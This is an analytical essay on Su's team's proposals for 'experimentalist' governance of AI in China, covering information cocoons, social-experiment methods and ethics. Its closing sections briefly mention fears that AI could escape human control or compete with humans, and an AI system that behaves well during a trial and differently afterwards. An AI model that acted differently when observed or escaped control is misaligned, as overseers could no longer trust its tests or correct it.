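Su's team starts from the claim that generative AI, which produces text and images after training on huge amounts of data, has broken the human monopoly on creating knowledge. The team argues that this changes how people produce, share and check knowledge. It also affects trust, because a program that converses like a person blurs the line between human and machine. AI may then gain an authority of its own by steering public opinion or even intervening in decisions. The team is more tentative about this last change than about the first.

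The team also argues that government bureaucracies drew much of their power from knowing things other people didn't, and that data networks are removing this advantage. Whoever controls an important algorithm or dataset can have far more influence than their formal rank suggests. The team therefore expects "command-and-control" policies, meaning orders backed by penalties, to stop working. It also has little faith in the declarations and initiatives that experts produce by projecting the past forward in a straight line.

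So the rules have to come from practice. The team writes that ordinary people, from China's Loess Plateau to the deserts of Africa, are already testing where the boundary between human and machine intelligence should lie. Society can learn from these attempts by acting, reviewing the results and adjusting. The team calls this experimentalist governance and considers it the only feasible way to deal with so much uncertainty.

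The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to government, since AI could upset knowledge and trust without making government orders useless. In January 2022 China's internet regulator and three other departments issued rules, later excerpted by 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）, that forbid platforms to design recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending. These rules are command and control, and they address one of the problems Su worries about. They may not work, but the team gives no evidence that such rules have failed. The same chapter describes city-wide data systems that make government more efficient and precise, so AI may strengthen some bureaucracies.

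"The only feasible way" is also too strong. Su's colleague Xue Lan recommends "agile governance", in which laws set the principles, codes of conduct guide companies, and technical standards cover the details. Governments revise all three as they learn more about the technology. Su and Huang Cui took a more balanced view in their December 2019 essay, which called for China to combine market-led institutions that favour risk-taking with institutions, led by human and social concerns, that favour safety.

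The argument holds up better if it claims only that governments should use experiments to find out which orders to give. Xu Lei's *Experimentalist Governance* (2026) describes something like this. Xu, who studies the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, takes the basic cycle from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. A central body sets broad goals and ways to measure them, local bodies try their own methods, everyone compares results, and the centre revises the goals. Xu also wants officials to be able to stop a trial that becomes dangerous, which requires an order.

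Xu's best example is self-driving cars. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two car models that drive themselves under certain conditions, but only on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing and within speed limits. Several local governments had already made rules about who is responsible for an accident, and Xu writes that this experience is informing plans for a national law. However, a gradual loss of trust in experts is much harder than a crash to measure or to trace to a particular product.

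### Five features and ten problems

Su and Wei Yuming, a colleague at the institute, developed much of this account in the article *Towards an Intelligent Society* (2025). The team's book cites it as the source of the five features of an intelligent society.

Information is abundant because collecting, storing and spreading it has become very cheap, so people receive more than they can check. For example, a news app may keep showing readers stories like the ones they have already opened. Su and Wei call the result an "information cocoon" and blame it for making groups more extreme. Instant feedback is the quick reward people get from, for example, swiping to the next clip in a short-video app. The worry is that such rewards crowd out careful thought and lead people to prefer immediate satisfaction to stable relationships.

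Reshaped cognition covers changes in ideas that people used to take for granted, such as authorship. If a program paints a picture, a copyright system designed for human creators may not make clear who owns it. Food delivery is a familiar example of dissolving organisations. A courier who works through a platform has flexible hours but no *danwei*, the work unit that traditionally gave Chinese employees security and a place in society. The last feature, newly powerful margins, refers to scattered people finding each other online and acting together. Patients with a rare disease, for instance, might campaign for a drug when none of them could have got much attention alone.

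These cases are recognisable, but most come from the internet and smartphones and predate generative AI, so they are weak evidence that AI in particular has created a new form of society. The team also writes that society is becoming flatter while the big technology companies grow more powerful. Both could be true, but that would mean power has moved to new owners without spreading out much.

At the October 2026 forum, 肖 reports, Su named ten problems for researchers to study:

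1. information cocoons
2. group polarisation
3. manipulation of public opinion
4. the power of platforms
5. AI's demand for energy
6. internet addiction
7. "knowledge chaos"
8. changes in employment
9. "long-tail power", or the combined influence of many small groups
10. "machine mind" (机器心智)

Su did not explain "machine mind" in the reported speech. The team's book comes closest to explaining it, describing AI as able to think independently of human biological intelligence and proposing research on whether AI is a subject, meaning an actor in its own right. Su probably had this in mind, but nothing in the speech indicates whether the term includes consciousness.

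Su and Wei want governments to move from governing with AI towards governing a society full of AI. Lyu makes the same distinction in *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance*, calling the first the current model and the second the future one. All but one or two of Su's ten problems concern the second, and a government that only checks whether its new software saves time will miss them.

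### How a social experiment measures an effect

Su and Huang's 2019 essay defined a social experiment as one in which researchers take advantage of a political process, a social process or a new technology that happens to create conditions close to those of an ideal experiment. Su returned to the subject in *Evidence-Based Research on Intelligent Society Governance by Social Experiments* (2022). The team's book draws on that essay when it recommends experiments to find out how AI changes companies and how people's thinking becomes polarised. Su and Huang also wrote a 2023 book on the theory and methods of social experiments, *社会实验理论与方法评介*.

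Wang Siqi (2018), in *公共管理与政策研究中的实地实验*, a paper on field experiments in public policy, gives the standard account of an ideal experiment, which uses random assignment. If researchers toss a coin to decide which care homes get an AI monitor, the two groups of homes will differ only by chance at the start. With enough homes, a clear gap between the groups afterwards is probably due to the monitor. Su and Huang's definition requires only conditions "close to" this ideal. Researchers may therefore have to compare homes that chose the monitor for their own reasons with similar homes that did not.

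Here is an invented example. Residents' average satisfaction rises from 60 to 70 out of 100 in homes that install the monitor. In similar homes without it, satisfaction rises from 60 to 66 over the same period, perhaps because the food improved everywhere. The estimated effect of the monitor is the difference between the two changes:

(70 − 60) − (66 − 60) = 4 points

Comparing the two groups reduces the monitor's estimated effect from 10 points to 4, but it assumes that satisfaction in the first group would also have risen by 6 points without the monitor. If the managers who bought it also hired more nurses, some of the 4 points are due to the extra nurses. Researchers can check whether satisfaction in the two groups moved together in earlier years, though that doesn't rule out another change that happened when the monitor was introduced. With only a few homes, the 4-point difference could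 also be due to chance.

Su and Huang cite the Hawthorne studies, carried out at an American factory about a century ago, as a large social experiment on how people think and behave in an industrial society. These studies are now best known for the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people act differently because they know someone is studying them. Residents who get a new monitor might also be responding to the extra attention they enjoy. Researchers can reduce this difficulty by visiting both groups equally often.

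The Chinese government has sometimes asked for less than the method can provide. Its 2021 plan, for example, called for a correlation between AI use and older people's happiness, which would not show that AI made them happier. A well-funded home may have both a monitor and happier residents even if the monitor has no effect on them.

Su's 2019 essay with Huang, the opening of the team's book and the reported 2026 speech include no experiment by Su's group whose design and results have been published. 肖's report gives no findings from the group's experiment on AI agents.

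Tong Lili, who is outside Su's group, presents Beijing Normal University's test of 100 education apps as an experiment on whether such apps lighten pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. Tong describes no comparison group and no measure of how much the pupils learned or how long they worked, so the test can't show whether the apps do either.

### Consent, outdated results and chosen sites

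AI social experiments are partly meant to solve ethical problems, but they can also create them. In *Ethical Concerns on Social Experiments of Artificial Intelligence*, Yu Xue and Li Lun (2023) raise concerns about privacy, deception and "dirty hands", a philosophers' term for doing something wrong for a good purpose. Xu adds that experimenters often simplify risk warnings and give people less time to decide whether to take part.

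In reply, Xu proposes giving participants a clear explanation, asking for separate or written consent when the risk is high, and letting people leave at any stage without giving a reason. Tong also wants participants to know about the experiment and wants an independent third party to organise it. These rules suit a care home where each resident can refuse a monitor, but they work less well when a city installs AI cameras at every junction, because residents can't avoid the streets. In that case, some form of public approval, such as the hearings Xu suggests, would have to replace individual consent.

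It may also be unclear who should answer for any harm. Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024), in *Intelligence Social Experiments*, call this a "responsibility gap" and divide it into gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm. They recommend "meaningful human control", which broadly means that people must understand a system and be able to direct it, so that someone can fairly be held responsible. Xu's proposals could widen the gap by excusing companies from liability for some unexpected technical faults if they had followed an approved plan. Companies would be more willing to take part, but an injured participant might have nobody to claim from unless the government paid compensation.

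AI products can also change during an experiment. Xu warns that an update can make a result useless, which is a problem for Su and Huang because they want long experiments. If the company in the invented example replaced its monitor's software halfway through, the 4 points would not describe either version. The best reply is to repeat the experiment and concentrate on human reactions that are likely to last, such as any dislike residents have of a camera in the bedroom.

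A harder problem is that researchers are losing their comparison groups, because homes, schools and offices without AI are becoming scarce. Su and Huang urged China to act while AI use was just beginning and had not yet locked society into one path. The team itself says generative AI has since transformed society. Researchers can still compare places that adopt AI at different times, or different ways of using it, but it is getting too late to measure the effect of AI as a whole.

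Another objection is that officials chose the 92 national bases from among applicants, so the bases don't represent the whole country. Xu makes a similar point about trials that include only leading companies or particular groups of people. A fair comparison inside one base can still show what AI did there, and the government could answer much of the objection by choosing at random among suitable applicants, adding some ordinary places and requiring every site to publish its results, including the bad ones.

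### Harms too large for trial and error

Su and Huang propose starting with small experiments when a technology is dangerous, so that researchers can identify problems before they affect many people. Xu would also ban some experiments, expand risky ones only after a safe first stage, and stop them immediately if something went badly wrong. These measures are probably enough for a care-home monitor.

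Some harms, however, appear only on a large scale. Researchers who give an AI tutor to one school learn little about what would happen to teachers' jobs if every school had one. Yu Xue (2024), in *Experimental Methodology of Ethical Governance in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests combining social experiments with "computational experiments", which simulate a situation on a computer. Simulations let researchers repeat a disaster without hurting anyone, but the results depend on what the builders thought to include. Where a single failure would be intolerable, governments need to set limits in advance, but Su's team expects orders of this sort to fail.

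Su has written about dangers of this size. In 2019 Su and Huang divided fears about AI into two kinds, loss of control over the technology and upheaval in the social order. They cited Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk on loss of control, and described the worry that machines able to make decisions like humans could escape control and enslave or exterminate people. To illustrate a danger people might face, they mentioned the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth*, in which an astronaut suspects a space station's control system of defecting. On social upheaval, they cited the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thinks the real threat is to jobs and the distribution of wealth.

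Su and Huang didn't estimate how likely either outcome was. They listed loss of control among the risks to avoid, but they traced AI's harmful effects mainly to the shock to human civilisation and its values. They also thought AI might free people from dangerous and repetitive work, and even let those who don't work live comfortably.

The team's later book discusses autonomous AI more directly. The team warns that AI agents may gain considerable autonomy after training and even become strong enough to compete with humans. They expect agents to join people and organisations as participants in society, so governments may have to decide what rights and duties agents have. Su and Wei link AI's future as an independent actor to conflicts over values, economic disorder, a society too complex to manage, confusion about knowledge and soaring energy use. They do not list human extinction, though an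 AI that could compete with humans might cause much worse than economic disorder.

Su's team mentions nuclear war in only one clause. Citing a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the team writes that AI may change the nature of strategy and war and raise the risk of nuclear conflict, but doesn't explain how. AI might, for instance, give a false warning of an attack or leave leaders less time to decide, and these dangers would need different precautions.

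Neither the 2019 essay nor the opening of the team's book discusses technical alignment, the work of designing, training and testing AI systems so that they do what people intend. Su and Huang come closest when they call for attention to ethics from the research stage onwards and for technical standards on data and algorithms. But their main remedy is research on AI's social effects, which they say must advance alongside the technology to remove the underlying worries. That is a reasonable approach to lost jobs or lonely care-home residents. It helps much less with an AI system that behaves well during a trial and differently afterwards, because a social experiment measures effects on people, not the system's goals.
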